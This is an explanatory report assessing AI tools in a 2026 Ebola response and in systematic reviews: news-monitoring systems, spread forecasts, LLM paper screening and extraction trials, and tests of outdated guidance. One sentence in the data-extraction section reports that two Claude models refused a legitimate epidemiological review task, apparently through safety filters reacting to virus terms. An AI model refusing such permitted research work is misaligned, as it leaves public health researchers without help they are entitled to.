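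These records could help people who write public messages. If journalists report that local clinics have run out of vaccine, a message urging everyone to get vaccinated will frustrate people. But article counts reflect what journalists chose to cover. Few articles about vaccine hesitancy may mean that few people were hesitant, or only that reporters wrote more about hospital beds.

The study was retrospective, so the researchers already knew which outbreaks to look for. It showed that the articles contained useful context, but not whether an agency would find it in time or make better decisions with it. People read and coded the articles by hand, which would be slow in an outbreak on the scale of the Ebola epidemic. An LLM could probably do much of this coding now, and the four sets of hand-coded articles would make a good benchmark for it.

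### Outbreaks that don't make the news

A system that monitors the news can't find an outbreak that nobody has reported. The Korean evaluation recommended adding more sources and languages, and users in Ghana told EIOS they hoped version 2.0 would include more local sources. WHO acknowledges that websites miss places where few people have internet access, and is working with the UN's technology office on software that transcribes radio broadcasts, which reach many of these places.

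EIOS may miss reports in a local language because it has no sources in that language or because its rules lack the words people there use for an illness. Speech recognition also tends to be worse for languages with few recordings to learn from. Adding a radio station therefore helps only if the software can transcribe the broadcasts and its rules include the words used in them.

The Ebola epidemic shows how an outbreak can go undetected even while health workers are seeing patients. In August, WHO said that genetic sequencing dated the start to February, about three months before the DRC declared the outbreak. Bagalwa and Banchereau (2026) reported in *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* that health workers had mistaken some early cases for malaria and typhoid. No software and few analysts would have flagged a local news story about malaria deaths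 in Ituri as unusual.

Testing also caused delays, because the first tests were for the more common type of Ebola. Bundibugyo virus differs genetically from other Ebola species by more than 30%. *Emergency Scientific Consultation* (2026), from the French infectious disease research agency ANRS MIE, warned that this difference makes many existing diagnostic tools unusable. So even if a news system had flagged the deaths in March and an official had followed up, the laboratory might have ruled out Ebola. If EIOS picked up a signal in those months, it did not lead to a diagnosis before May.

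### EIOS during the Ebola epidemic

Staff have used EIOS daily since then. In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), Etien Luc Koua, who manages health emergency intelligence at WHO's Africa office, described how they scan for new signals both in affected provinces and in those the virus has not reached. The system covers news, social media and, in some countries, local radio. Of the 47 countries in WHO's African region, 44 now use it.

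Koua credits epidemic intelligence with cutting the time it takes to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing which outbreaks they cover and what date the count starts from. The current Ebola outbreak took 20 days to confirm after the first known patient fell ill, or about three months if the count starts in February. A two-day average may be realistic for familiar diseases that local staff recognise at once.

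It would also be hard to know how much of the gain is due to AI. Koua describes many other digital tools, including a phone-based system for handling alerts, software for routine disease reports from clinics, and a shared database where staff see new laboratory results the same day. A before-and-after comparison measures all these changes together. To isolate the effect of EIOS, an agency could record where it first heard about each event and when the same news reached it by other routes.

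### Situation reports in an hour

During an outbreak, agencies publish situation reports, which are regular official summaries of cases, deaths and the response. In October 2026, Euronews' *La OMS y Anthropic emplean la IA para acelerar la respuesta médica* (2026) reported that WHO and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were using AI in the Ebola response in the DRC. The English version, Euronews' *AI in healthcare* (2026), reported that AI cut the time needed to produce a situation report from a day to an hour, and included experts' warnings about opaque systems and unresolved risks.

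Neither WHO nor Anthropic appears to have published a detailed account of the project or of how anyone measured the time saved. The saving is plausible, because an LLM can turn new tables and last week's report into a draft within minutes, but it matters whether the hour includes checking. Someone still has to compare every figure in the draft with its source, which takes about as long as before unless staff do it less carefully.

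Even if the hour includes checking, the benefit is mostly for staff. If a day means eight working hours, AI saves seven hours per report, which for a weekly report is nearly a fifth of one person's week. That is valuable in an overstretched team. The public would get the report a few hours sooner, but its figures could still be several days old because of delays in testing and reporting.

When a model drafts a new report from an old one, it may keep a sentence that was true last week but no longer is, such as "no vaccine trial has begun", because nothing in the new tables contradicts it. Reviewers can easily miss this error because the sentence reads well and was once correct, so they should check the unchanged sentences as well as the new numbers.

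A fair test would be simple to run. Two teams could prepare the same report from the same data, one with AI and one without, and record their total hours, including time spent checking. Experts who didn't know which team had used AI could then count the errors in both reports. Without such a test, the claim of one hour is a reason for other agencies to try the method, but little evidence that it is safe.

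### PDX and the warning about Uganda

The Preparedness Data Exchange (PDX) is WHO's attempt to estimate risk before cases appear. The main public account is the WHO Foundation's *Why AI Will Speed up the Next Ebola Response* (2026). PDX combines information from hundreds of sources, including country data, satellite data on climate and the environment, reports on animal health and alerts from WHO's own warning system. For Ebola, the factors include the bushmeat trade, deforestation, people's movements and where the virus has infected people before. PDX can't diagnose an outbreak, because that still requires laboratory testing.

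The WHO Foundation's main example is from 15 May 2026, the day the laboratory in Kinshasa identified the outbreak. That day, PDX put the probability of spread to Uganda at 80%. Ugandan laboratories then confirmed cases, and the Foundation concluded that the signal "had proved its strength".

The dates don't support that conclusion. A hospital in Kampala, Uganda's capital, admitted a patient on 11 May, four days before the warning. On 15 May, the day of the warning, Uganda's health ministry confirmed a case imported from the DRC, as WHO reported, and declared an outbreak. PDX was right that Uganda was in danger, but the virus was already there before the warning.

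The warning would also have been easy to make without AI. Ituri borders Uganda, people cross that border every day, and Ebola had spread from the eastern DRC to Uganda in 2019. Any epidemiologist who heard the news from Kinshasa would have put Uganda at or near the top of the list of countries at risk. To show that PDX adds something, WHO would need to compare PDX's estimates with the predictions of a simple rule, such as "neighbouring countries with busy borders are at high risk".

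A single correct warning also can't show whether 80% was the right estimate. A system that gave ten countries an 80% chance and was right about one would look just as good in the Foundation's example. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and checking that takes dozens of forecasts. To allow this check, WHO could publish every PDX estimate with its date, including those for places where nothing happened.

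A warning about Ituri itself would have been more useful. *How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak* (Akwagyiram, 2026) reports that WHO's Africa office announced an AI-driven early warning platform in March 2026. The platform, which appears to be PDX, produces risk profiles of an area and has a chatbot that officials can use to ask questions about the data. The virus had already been spreading since February. The WHO Foundation describes no warning about Ituri before the laboratory result.

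The Foundation raises money for WHO, and its article says PDX needs more funding, engineers and computing to reach all 47 countries in the region. The account may still be accurate, but it probably features the system's best moment for that reason. PDX could still help agencies decide where to send test kits and train staff in quiet periods, when even a rough ranking of risk is useful.

### LOVS and the odds of a spillover

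Another tool, the Latent Outbreak Visibility System (LOVS), is more openly documented. Apolitical, a website for public servants, has published a detailed account of how LOVS works. One person built it and maintains it with the help of AI coding tools, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

LOVS collects what the DRC's health authorities, WHO, UNICEF and aid groups publish about the epidemic. It had gathered more than 7,000 claims and data points from 305 documents and other sources, each with a link to its origin. A map shows the estimated probability that the virus will spread to neighbouring health zones. Users can ask questions in ordinary language and get answers with citations. A technical page gives an estimate of how many cases the official counts miss.

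Combining sources in this way can prevent some misleading summaries. For example, the confirmed count in a health zone may stop rising because the outbreak is ending, or because fighting keeps health workers out. LOVS can put the flat count beside a report of restricted access, so readers can see that the real number is probably higher. The collection also holds thousands of statements that later reports have revised or replaced, so the accuracy of the answers depends on how well the system handles dates.

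The most striking claim is that on 20 April 2026 LOVS, then still a prototype, predicted at least one new laboratory-confirmed filovirus spillover in sub-Saharan Africa within six months. Filoviruses include the Ebola and Marburg viruses, and a spillover is an infection that passes from an animal to a person. The DRC's outbreak was confirmed 24 days later, by the developer's count.

To help judge the forecast, the table lists outbreaks in the region over the five years before 2026 that appear to have started with a new spillover. It leaves out several that scientists traced to survivors of earlier outbreaks.

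| Year | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | Marburg in Guinea |
| 2022 | Ebola in the DRC | Marburg in Ghana, Ebola in Uganda |
| 2023 | Marburg in Equatorial Guinea and in Tanzania | None |
| 2024 | None | Marburg in Rwanda |
| 2025 | Marburg in Tanzania, Ebola in Uganda | Ebola in the DRC, Marburg in Ethiopia |

Seven of the ten half-years had at least one outbreak. Treating the 11 outbreaks as random events at a steady rate of 2.2 a year gives a similar chance of at least one in six months, 1 − e^(−1.1), or about 67%. So anyone who made the same forecast at a random time in those years would have been right about two times out of three.

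The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the true chance is 70%, always forecasting 70% will average 0.21, while always forecasting certainty will average 0.30. Apolitical gives no probability for the LOVS forecast. If the forecast meant "certain", it would have scored perfectly this time, but the same approach would do worse over many forecasts than forecasting the historical rate.

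A narrower forecast would have been more impressive. The current outbreak is the DRC's 17th since 1976, and 16 outbreaks in about 50 years gives roughly a 15% chance in any six months, though the recent rate has been higher. A correct forecast that named the DRC, or better still Ituri, could also have helped officials decide where to look. The virus had already been spreading for about two months by 20 April, so in this case LOVS predicted when a laboratory would find it.

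To its credit, LOVS published later forecasts with dates and then scored them. On 22 June, it forecast that the DRC would have more than 1,965 confirmed cases and at least 988 confirmed deaths by 19 July. The official counts were 2,423 cases and 967 deaths, so the forecast was right about cases and narrowly wrong about deaths.

The case forecast was fairly easy to make. Confirmed cases had risen from 321 on 2 June to about 1,000 on 21 June, and extending that straight line to 19 July gives about 2,000, close to the threshold in the forecast. The developer could make the record much more informative by publishing a simple forecast like this beside each LOVS forecast and scoring both.

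The developer also used LLMs to analyse the collected evidence on 12 June and sent the resulting priorities to UNICEF. UNICEF's new response plan, published at the end of July, included most of the same priorities, and Apolitical describes this as a lead of about six weeks. UNICEF may have used the material, or its planners may have reached the same conclusions from the same public reports. Some overlap is also likely because Ebola plans share many elements, including contact tracing, infection control and work with communities.

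The account makes a similar claim about gaps between organisations, such as the handover from contact tracing to patient care. LOVS flagged such gaps in an area with few cases, and cases in one province then rose noticeably between mid-June and late July. But confirmed cases nationally more than doubled between 21 June and 19 July, so many areas that LOVS had not flagged probably got worse too. Comparing flagged and unflagged areas that had similar case numbers in June would show whether the warnings identified places where the response was about to fail.

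## Trials of AI in screening papers and extracting data

Screening papers and extracting data take up much of the time in a systematic review, and researchers have tested AI on these steps more than on any others. The tools are fast, but LLMs working alone have missed more relevant studies than two people would, and they are worse at extracting numbers than at screening papers. The only randomised trial of an LLM on outbreak papers was too small to determine how much time it saves.

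### How a model screens an abstract

Someone screening papers for a review of measles might ask whether each paper is original research, whether it is about people, and whether measles is its main focus. A paper moves on to the next stage only if all three answers are yes. When an LLM does the screening, software puts the title, the abstract and a question into a prompt, and the model returns an answer. In many systems, the model also returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a short explanation.

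Small details in the prompt can matter. Ruan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for the science of evidence synthesis*, gave four LLMs the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers, half of which described randomised trials, and asked them to identify the trials. The models wrongly rejected between 7.8% and 13% of the trials. The prompt told them to answer "no" if they had too little information to decide, whereas a human screener would normally keep such a paper and check the full text. A different instruction might have reduced the number of trials missed.

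The LLMs took between 20 and 100 minutes to process all 1,000 papers. They wrongly kept fewer than 4% of the papers that weren't trials, compared with 22% for RobotSearch, an older program built to recognise trials. But RobotSearch missed only 6.4% of the trials, so it may still be the better choice for a team that needs to miss as few as possible. Every paper in the sample came from a database of retractions, so the results may differ for papers that haven't been retracted.

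### How many papers people miss

Human reviewers also miss relevant papers. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* summarises a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues in which members of an online crowd screened abstracts. A single reviewer missed 13% of the relevant studies on average, and two reviewers missed 3%. Many rapid reviews use one reviewer because it cuts screening time by about 60%.

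Volunteers can screen papers well even in an emergency. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, volunteers screened papers for four reviews, taking about 48 hours or less for each, and missed four of the 109 studies that belonged in them (3.7%). One of the missed studies described how the Italian town of Vo suppressed its outbreak, and was directly relevant to a review of universal screening.

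An LLM that misses 10% of relevant papers would therefore be better than one reviewer but worse than two. Whether it is good enough depends on how many reviewers an agency would otherwise use.

### Screening for a database of outbreak figures

The Global Repository of Epidemiological Parameters (grEPI) is a planned public database of the figures that outbreak modellers need, such as incubation periods. The Public Health Agency of Canada, WHO and others are building software to find the papers for it. In *Enhancing Evidence Synthesis Efficiency*, Hu, Tomini and colleagues (2025) tested the screening step, using the three questions above, on 2,000 papers that two people had already screened for a measles review.

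The software asks the model each question, then asks again with the first answer removed and "none of the above" added to the options. If the model chooses "none of the above", the software keeps the first answer. If it chooses something else, the software runs the model several more times with different settings and takes a majority vote. A person can review papers with low confidence scores or conflicting answers. Before the main run, reviewers correct the model's answers on 100 to 300 papers, and the software adds their feedback to the prompt.

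| Model | Papers sorted correctly without people | Papers sent to people | Papers sorted correctly with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 13.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o, reworded measles question | 83.6% | 20.4% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.2% | 28.8% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (small version) | 84.2% | 26.7% | 86.4% |
| Phi-4 | 88.9% | 7.7% | 92.1% |

In the second row, GPT-4o did worse on its own but better with human help after Hu and colleagues changed "Is the main focus of this study about measles disease?" to "Is this study reporting on measles disease?" The vaguer question produced more conflicting answers, so the software sent more of the difficult papers to people. The prompt that does best when tested without people may therefore not be the best one for a team to use.

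Hu and colleagues report these percentages as both accuracy and recall, but they probably don't show the share of relevant papers found. Every model's overall accuracy and recall are identical, which happens when researchers average recall over relevant and irrelevant papers together. About 754 of the 2,000 papers were relevant, and GPT-4o mini with human help misclassified 94 papers. It could have missed anywhere from none of the relevant papers, if all 94 were irrelevant papers that it kept, to 12.5% of them, if all 94 were relevant papers that it rejected. A single reviewer misses about as many as the higher figure.

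The scores in the last column are also calculated as if people always made the right decision on the papers they received. If they had misjudged one in ten, GPT-4o mini's score would have dropped from 95.3% to about 92.4%. And the software can't send people every mistake, because the models often gave wrong answers with high confidence ratings. The correlation between confidence and a correct answer ranged from 0.17 to 0.42 across the three questions, where 1 would be a perfect match.

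### Three years of use at Health Evidence

Most of these tests use old papers, but a Canadian team has reported on several years of real use. Health Evidence, a website run from McMaster University, has rated the quality of more than 10,000 published reviews on public health, and its staff search for new ones every month. In *Leveraging AI to Optimize Maintenance of Health Evidence*, Rogers, Miller and colleagues (2025) describe how they added a classifier from DistillerSR, a commercial review program. The classifier learns from past screening decisions and is older technology than an LLM.

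The team trained the software on 43,273 references and tested it on 72,686 newer ones that staff had screened by hand. The team then looked for the highest threshold that would lose no more than five reviews a year, or about 1% of the number that staff usually add. At the chosen threshold of 0.17, the software removed 71% of references and had a recall of 94.8%. It wrongly rejected 32 references at the abstract stage, including seven that staff had later added to the website.

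Three of those seven were about COVID-19. The classifier's training data ended in 2018, so it included no papers on the disease. Rogers and colleagues did not count these three as errors, and set up a separate hand search for new topics. That is a reasonable fix for a website that covers all of public health, but for an agency facing a new disease, these would have been the most important papers in the set. Counting them would have put the loss above the team's own 1% limit.

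From November 2020 to 2023, the software removed 190,966 of 272,253 references. The team estimates that this saved 382 hours, based on its usual speed of 500 references an hour. That is about 127 hours a year, or three working weeks, for a team with thousands of new references every month. In four later checks covering 23,602 references, staff found only one wrongly rejected reference that belonged on the website. A team doing a single small review would probably spend more time setting up the software than it saved.

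### When a missed study changes the answer

The most relevant test for a serious outbreak used reviews of viruses such as Ebola, Lassa and Zika. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) presents AgentSLR, software that uses an LLM for each step of a review, and compares the LLM's decisions with those of specialists at Imperial College London. When gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, screened abstracts and then full texts, it found 81% of the studies that the specialists had included. When it screened only the full texts of papers whose abstracts people had approved, it found 92%.

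The second figure is somewhat inflated because the human decisions came from the same reviews that supplied the correct answers, so by definition people lost no relevant papers at the abstract stage. The model also found 89% when it skipped the abstracts and went straight to the full texts, which suggests that much of the loss came from judging papers by their abstracts alone. Skipping the abstracts took more than twice as long, however, and raised the cost of converting the papers to text from $37 to $303.

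For a review with 200 relevant studies, the number lost is 200 × (1 − recall).

| Who screens | Recall | Relevant studies lost out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 97.5% | 5 |
| Health Evidence's classifier | 94.8% | 10 |
| People on abstracts, then an LLM on full texts | 92% | 16 |
| One person | 86.6% | 27 |
| An LLM at both stages | 81% | 38 |

These figures come from different sets of papers and different stages of screening, so the order is only a rough guide.

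Losing 38 studies out of 200 may not change the answer if they resemble the other 162. Waffenschmidt, Sieben and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, checked whether missed studies changed the conclusions for 11 literature searches at a German health institute, with three people screening each search separately. Individual screeners missed 29 studies. Staff found 24 in other ways, such as by reading reference lists, and losing the remaining five did not change any conclusion. The most experienced screeners wrongly rejected about twice as many studies as those with average experience.

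The danger is greater for narrow questions. Suppose only three of the 200 studies are about pregnant women. If each has an 81% chance of passing screening, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.81³, or 47%. With two human reviewers, it is 7%.

One large study can also outweigh many small ones. In a hypothetical example, 72 of 400 treated patients died across four small trials of a drug, compared with 100 of 400 untreated patients. The drug appears to cut the death rate from 25% to 18%. But the software rejected a fifth trial, in which 258 of 1,000 treated patients and 230 of 1,000 untreated patients died. With all five trials included, 330 of 1,400 patients died in each group, so the drug no longer appears to reduce deaths.

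Software may also lose related studies together, as Health Evidence's classifier did with COVID-19, and a high average recall would not reveal the problem.

### Getting an incubation period into a table

To extract data, software first converts a paper's PDF into text. The LLM then checks whether the paper contains the kind of figure reviewers want and fills in a form with fixed fields. The form records the context of each number, without which the number is of little use. In an invented example, a paper on Bundibugyo reports: "The median incubation period was 7 days (95% CI 5–9) in 40 patients with a known exposure, compared with 9 days previously reported for Zaire ebolavirus."

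| Field | Correct entry | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 7 days | 9 days, from the earlier research |
| Type of average | Median | Mean |
| Meaning of "5–9" | Uncertainty about the median | Shortest and longest incubation periods |
| Patients | 40 with a known exposure | Everyone with the disease |

The third mistake could be dangerous. Health workers normally monitor people for 21 days after exposure to Ebola, because some fall ill much later than average. Someone who took 9 days as the longest possible incubation period might stop monitoring far too early, even though the model had copied both numbers correctly.

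AgentSLR tested five LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, on extracting data from papers, using 3,808 figures that specialists had extracted by hand. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.59 for filling in the fields for figures such as incubation periods. They did better at recognising that a paper contained such a figure (0.60 to 0.72) and at filling in details of past outbreaks (0.75 to 0.84). Newer models may do better.

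Six epidemiologists also rated the output of gpt-oss-120b. They judged 77% of the fields in its records of these figures accurate and rated its competence on this task 4.2 out of 7, close to the level they would want for a tool used under moderate supervision. One of its recurring errors was to record results cited from earlier research, like the 9 days in the example, as new findings.

An LLM that extracts data accurately on average can still do very badly on some data fields. Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, had LLMs extract information from 536 papers about simulations in which virtual people infect each other. GPT-5 was right about 82% of the time overall, but its accuracy on individual fields ranged from 32% to 100%, and was lowest on complex or subjective ones. Reviewers could safely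 spend less time checking the fields it extracts accurately, but would have to fill in others themselves.

The AgentSLR researchers estimate that the software needs 20 hours for a full review of one disease, compared with 385 hours of human work. The 20 hours don't include the time people spend checking the results. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but both refused the task, probably because safety filters reacted to terms used in epidemiology. An agency should find out before an emergency whether its chosen model will process papers about dangerous viruses.

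### Finding out what kind of evidence a paper offers

EpiLens, an open-source tool from the ISI Foundation in Turin, helps reviewers with a check they need to make before relying on a figure: whether it came from patients or from a simulation. The tool retrieves passages from each paper, and an LLM uses them to label the paper's type, data, geographical coverage and whether other researchers can get the data. Unlike the topic classifiers discussed earlier, it uses the body of the paper as well as the abstract. It can run entirely on an agency's own computers, which helps because some publishers don't allow users to send their papers to outside AI services.

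Perri, Cattuto and Paolotti (2026), in *EpiLens*, collected 2,297 papers on diseases with pandemic potential and had one person label 214 of them. They scored the model's labels for each paper by dividing the number it shared with the person by the number of different labels the two used in total. For example, if the person chose "Africa" and the model chose "Africa" and "Asia", the score is 0.5. The baseline below always predicts the most common answer without looking at the paper.

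| What the model labelled | Baseline | EpiLens with a local model |
|---|---|---|
| Geographical coverage | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Type of paper | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Type of data | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Access to the data | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The score of 0.86 for type of data is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the papers used traditional data and the baseline did almost as well. Access to the data was the hardest label. The model scored 0.21 with only the title and abstract, 0.54 when the software also supplied 15 relevant passages, and 0.41 with the whole paper, so more text isn't always better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.78 on the 122 papers that Perri and colleagues could legally send to an outside service.

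The local model also found only about two-thirds of the papers the person had labelled as based on models. An agency using it to separate observed figures from simulated ones would therefore make some serious mistakes. Only one person labelled the papers, so it is hard to know how often a second expert would have disagreed.

### The mpox trial

These studies compare AI with finished human work. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) instead timed reviewers working with and without AI at Japan's national reference centre for emerging infectious diseases.

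In a crossover trial, four doctors and a pharmacist, all experienced in evidence reviews, each worked on four English-language papers about mpox from a set of six. Each person worked both with and without an AI summary, in random order. In nine of the 20 tasks, the reviewer received a summary by OpenAI's o3 model, which gave the paper's theme, time, place and people studied, plus three to five main points in plain Japanese. In the other 11, the reviewer worked from the PDF and could use translation software but no other AI. For every task, reviewers filled in a web form with a summary of the paper, an assessment of it and a proposed clinical action.

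The tasks took 27.5 minutes on average with o3 and 34.5 minutes without. After adjusting for differences between reviewers and papers, Ishikane and colleagues estimated a saving of 7.9 minutes, or about 23%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster (p = 0.099), so the true saving could be large, small or zero. They had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 minutes, and the times varied more than they expected. By a rough calculation from the confidence interval, a trial would need about 60 tasks to have a good chance of confirming a saving of 7.9 minutes.

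If the estimate is right, the saving would be useful, at about 13 hours per 100 papers. Some of it may come from having a summary in the reviewers' own language, in which case people who read English easily would save less.

A specialist who did not know which tasks had used AI judged every summary to be accurate in both conditions. This is limited evidence of safety, because even if the true error rate with o3 were 28% per task, there would still be about a 5% chance of nine correct results in a row. The specialist was also the study's first author and had chosen the papers. The specialist judged whether the summaries captured the intended meaning, which is a looser test than checking whether every number is in the right column.

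The model also received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper. The papers averaged 3,365 words without references, so o3 probably received about half of a typical paper, possibly without the main results tables. The trial shows that specialists can produce accurate short summaries with help from an LLM, but not whether they would correctly extract 50 incubation periods.

### Many tests, few reports from practice

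A trial like this is rare. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues (2026) reviewed 222 publications from January 2021 to early 2025 that evaluated AI for evidence reviews. They found 65 tools. Screening was covered in 137 publications and data extraction in 58. Only one publication was a randomised trial, and it tested older software for judging the quality of studies. None of the 222 compared an LLM-based tool with an older machine-learning tool, so there was little evidence on whether a team like Health Evidence's should switch.

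Only nine publications reported effects on time or workload. They gave the share of papers that people could skip while still finding nearly all the relevant ones. Researchers can calculate this share without timing anyone, so it could easily leave out the hours that people spend writing prompts, fixing file formats and checking results.

Reports from working public health teams are even rarer. *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice* (Harrison, 2026) screened 5,400 records from January 2020 to July 2025 for accounts of how teams were using AI. Only eight qualified, two of them about evidence synthesis. Most of the eight did not rigorously test whether the AI worked.

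Harrison excluded outbreaks and looked only at uses relevant to high-income countries, so the review can't show how much agencies use AI in emergencies. It does suggest that few teams write up what they do even outside emergencies, when they have more opportunity. Many may be using LLMs without publishing anything about it. An agency looking for advice in an emergency would find plenty of accuracy scores but few accounts of what went wrong when another agency tried the same thing.

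### What human checking can catch

People are most useful early in screening, before the software discards anything, because they may never see a paper it wrongly rejects.

Another option is to have a person and an LLM screen every abstract separately and keep any paper that either selects. If the person misses 13.4% of relevant papers, the LLM misses 19%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 0.134 × 0.19, or 2.5%, which matches the rate for two human reviewers. In practice their mistakes will overlap, because vague abstracts are hard for both to judge, so the real figure would probably be higher. Someone would also have to read more irrelevant papers at the next stage.

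A person who reviews only the papers that the software classifies with low confidence will never see the ones it rejects with high confidence. Hu and colleagues recommend starting with a list of papers the team already knows are relevant and checking whether the software keeps them. Reviewers can also read a random sample of the rejected papers, though they may need a large one. If 1% of 5,000 rejected papers are relevant, a sample of 100 will contain only one relevant paper on average.

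Reviewers may also trust the software too much and accept wrong answers that they would have caught if they had done the work themselves. None of the studies in this section measured this over-reliance. The mpox trial could have done so if the researchers had planted errors in some of o3's summaries and counted how many the reviewers noticed. Future trials could add this test with little extra effort.

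Reviewers who rely too heavily on AI could leave many more errors in the extracted data. Suppose an LLM fills in 100 fields and gets 77 right, as in the epidemiologists' ratings of gpt-oss-120b. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors leaves about two in the table, while one who catches half leaves about 12. The careful reviewer has to find each number in the paper, which uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save. Tools like EpiLens make this easier by linking each answer to the passages behind it. But these links don't help the reviewer notice a second incubation period, on another page, that the model never extracted.

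### Current rules for using AI in reviews

The main guidance is Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE), a set of three papers by more than 30 contributors from review organisations around the world. The papers cover recommendations for everyone involved in reviews, how to build and evaluate tools, and how to choose and use them. *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, a slide presentation by Thomas and Hair for the US National Academies, sets out three possible decisions. A team can use a tool if there is strong evidence that it works for the intended purpose and its errors are manageable. If the evidence has gaps, the team can use the tool with extra safeguards. The team should not use the tool if nobody has tested it for that purpose or its risks are too great.

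RAISE also separates validation from verification. Validation means testing how well a tool performs in the review at hand. Thomas and Hair say teams need it for screening, data extraction and quality assessment. Verification means having a person check each output, which Thomas and Hair require for tasks such as drafting text or translating search terms.

Cochrane, which publishes many of the most trusted reviews in medicine, supports RAISE along with three similar organisations: the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under their joint position statement (Flemyng et al., 2025), authors may use AI if they can show that it won't undermine the quality of the review. People must oversee its use, and the authors remain responsible for the result. They must also report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, including the tool's name and version, the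 date they used it, what they used it for and why they considered it suitable. They don't normally have to report using AI to correct spelling or grammar.

For rapid reviews, the statement notes the 13% risk that a single reviewer will miss a relevant study, and suggests that AI could reduce that risk by acting as a second reviewer. This is a sensible use in an emergency, because the person still reads every abstract and the AI can only add papers.

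Neither document sets a minimum recall. Thomas and Hair say that the field has not agreed on how well AI must perform. Cochrane is planning a study called CESAR that will test AI methods inside real reviews, which should help the field decide.

Until then, each team has to choose its own standard and test its tool against it, which is hard with few papers. If a tool finds 48 of 50 relevant papers, its recall is 96%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 99.5%. The tool could be nearly as good as two reviewers or no better than one. Even if it finds 192 of 200, the lower end is only about 92%, and in the first weeks of an outbreak of a rare disease there may not be 200 relevant papers to test it on.

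## Tests of whether models keep up with changed guidance

Researchers have tested whether LLMs keep up when agencies revise their guidance. Most of these tests use clinical guidelines, which tell doctors how to diagnose and treat patients. When given the new text, the best models almost always detect that the advice has changed, but they miss part of the change in about one answer in five.

### Four causes of outdated answers

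Suppose someone asked a chatbot in September 2026 whether health workers could use Ervebo against Bundibugyo. By then, WHO had replaced its May guidance with an August version that still limited Ervebo to research but added a narrow exception. The chatbot could go wrong in four ways.

| Cause | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The change came after the training cut-off | A model with a cut-off in March 2026 answers from memory and knows neither document | Let the model search |
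| The search did not find the new document | The model receives only the May guidance | Improve the search |
| The search found both documents, and the model blended them | The answer mentions the August exception but limits it to controlled research | Remove or clearly label replaced documents |
| The model applied the new document only in part | The answer allows exceptional use but leaves out the need for reliable records | Check the answer against each condition in the new document |

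The cause of an error is often hard to work out from the answer. "Ervebo is only for research" could come from a failed search, a blend or a partial reading. Staff can tell which only if the system records the passages it gave the model.

### What models remember

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested models' memory of guidelines that the issuing organisation had revised. Their benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions. Each names a guideline and its year, and offers the current recommendation, an older one, two wrong options and "I do not know". An earlier benchmark, in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025), used invented "outdated" versions of 195 recommendations. Real outdated recommendations make a better test because models may have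 learned them from training data.

Without searching, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. It chose the other two wrong options only 2.9% of the time, so most of its wrong choices were outdated advice. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, chose the current recommendation 54.9% of the time and the outdated one 25.3%.

Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer. If the training cut-off were the main problem, accuracy would have stayed level for guidelines published before it and then dropped. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in training data than ones that other authors have cited for years. A cut-off date therefore overstates how current a model's information is. A model with a cut-off in March 2026 may have very little information about advice issued that February.

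The models were much worse at identifying which advice applied in the past. In 2022, the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity diagnosed obesity in adults from body mass index alone. Its 2024 guideline also requires evidence of excess body fat, such as a large waist, so the right diagnosis for the same patient can depend on the year in the question. On questions about the older guideline, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the current one. This matters to anyone reviewing past decisions, such as whether a clinic followed the advice in force at the time.

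In a harder test, the researchers asked models about an old recommendation and its replacement, each for every year from 2000 to 2026. A model that tracked the change correctly would switch from the old one to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did this in 3.6% of cases, apparently two out of 55, and its answers had no coherent pattern in 78%. The standard is very strict if one wrong answer counts as failure. Each case needs 54 answers, so a model that got each one right 95% of the time would get all 54 right in only about 6% of cases.

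### UK public health guidance with and without a search

Clinical guidelines are mostly for doctors, but the UK Health Security Agency has tested models on its own public health guidance, which covers topics from scabies to radiation and includes advice for the public. For *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), Harris, Grayson and colleagues used an LLM to write about 8,000 multiple-choice questions from 687 documents. Experts reviewed 800 of the questions and judged about 5.5% of those to be ambiguous or invalid.

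The researchers tested 24 models without a search tool. GPT-4.5 scored highest on the full set, with 92.5%. Five people who were not public health specialists scored 88% using ordinary search engines. They were advised to spend no more than two minutes per question.

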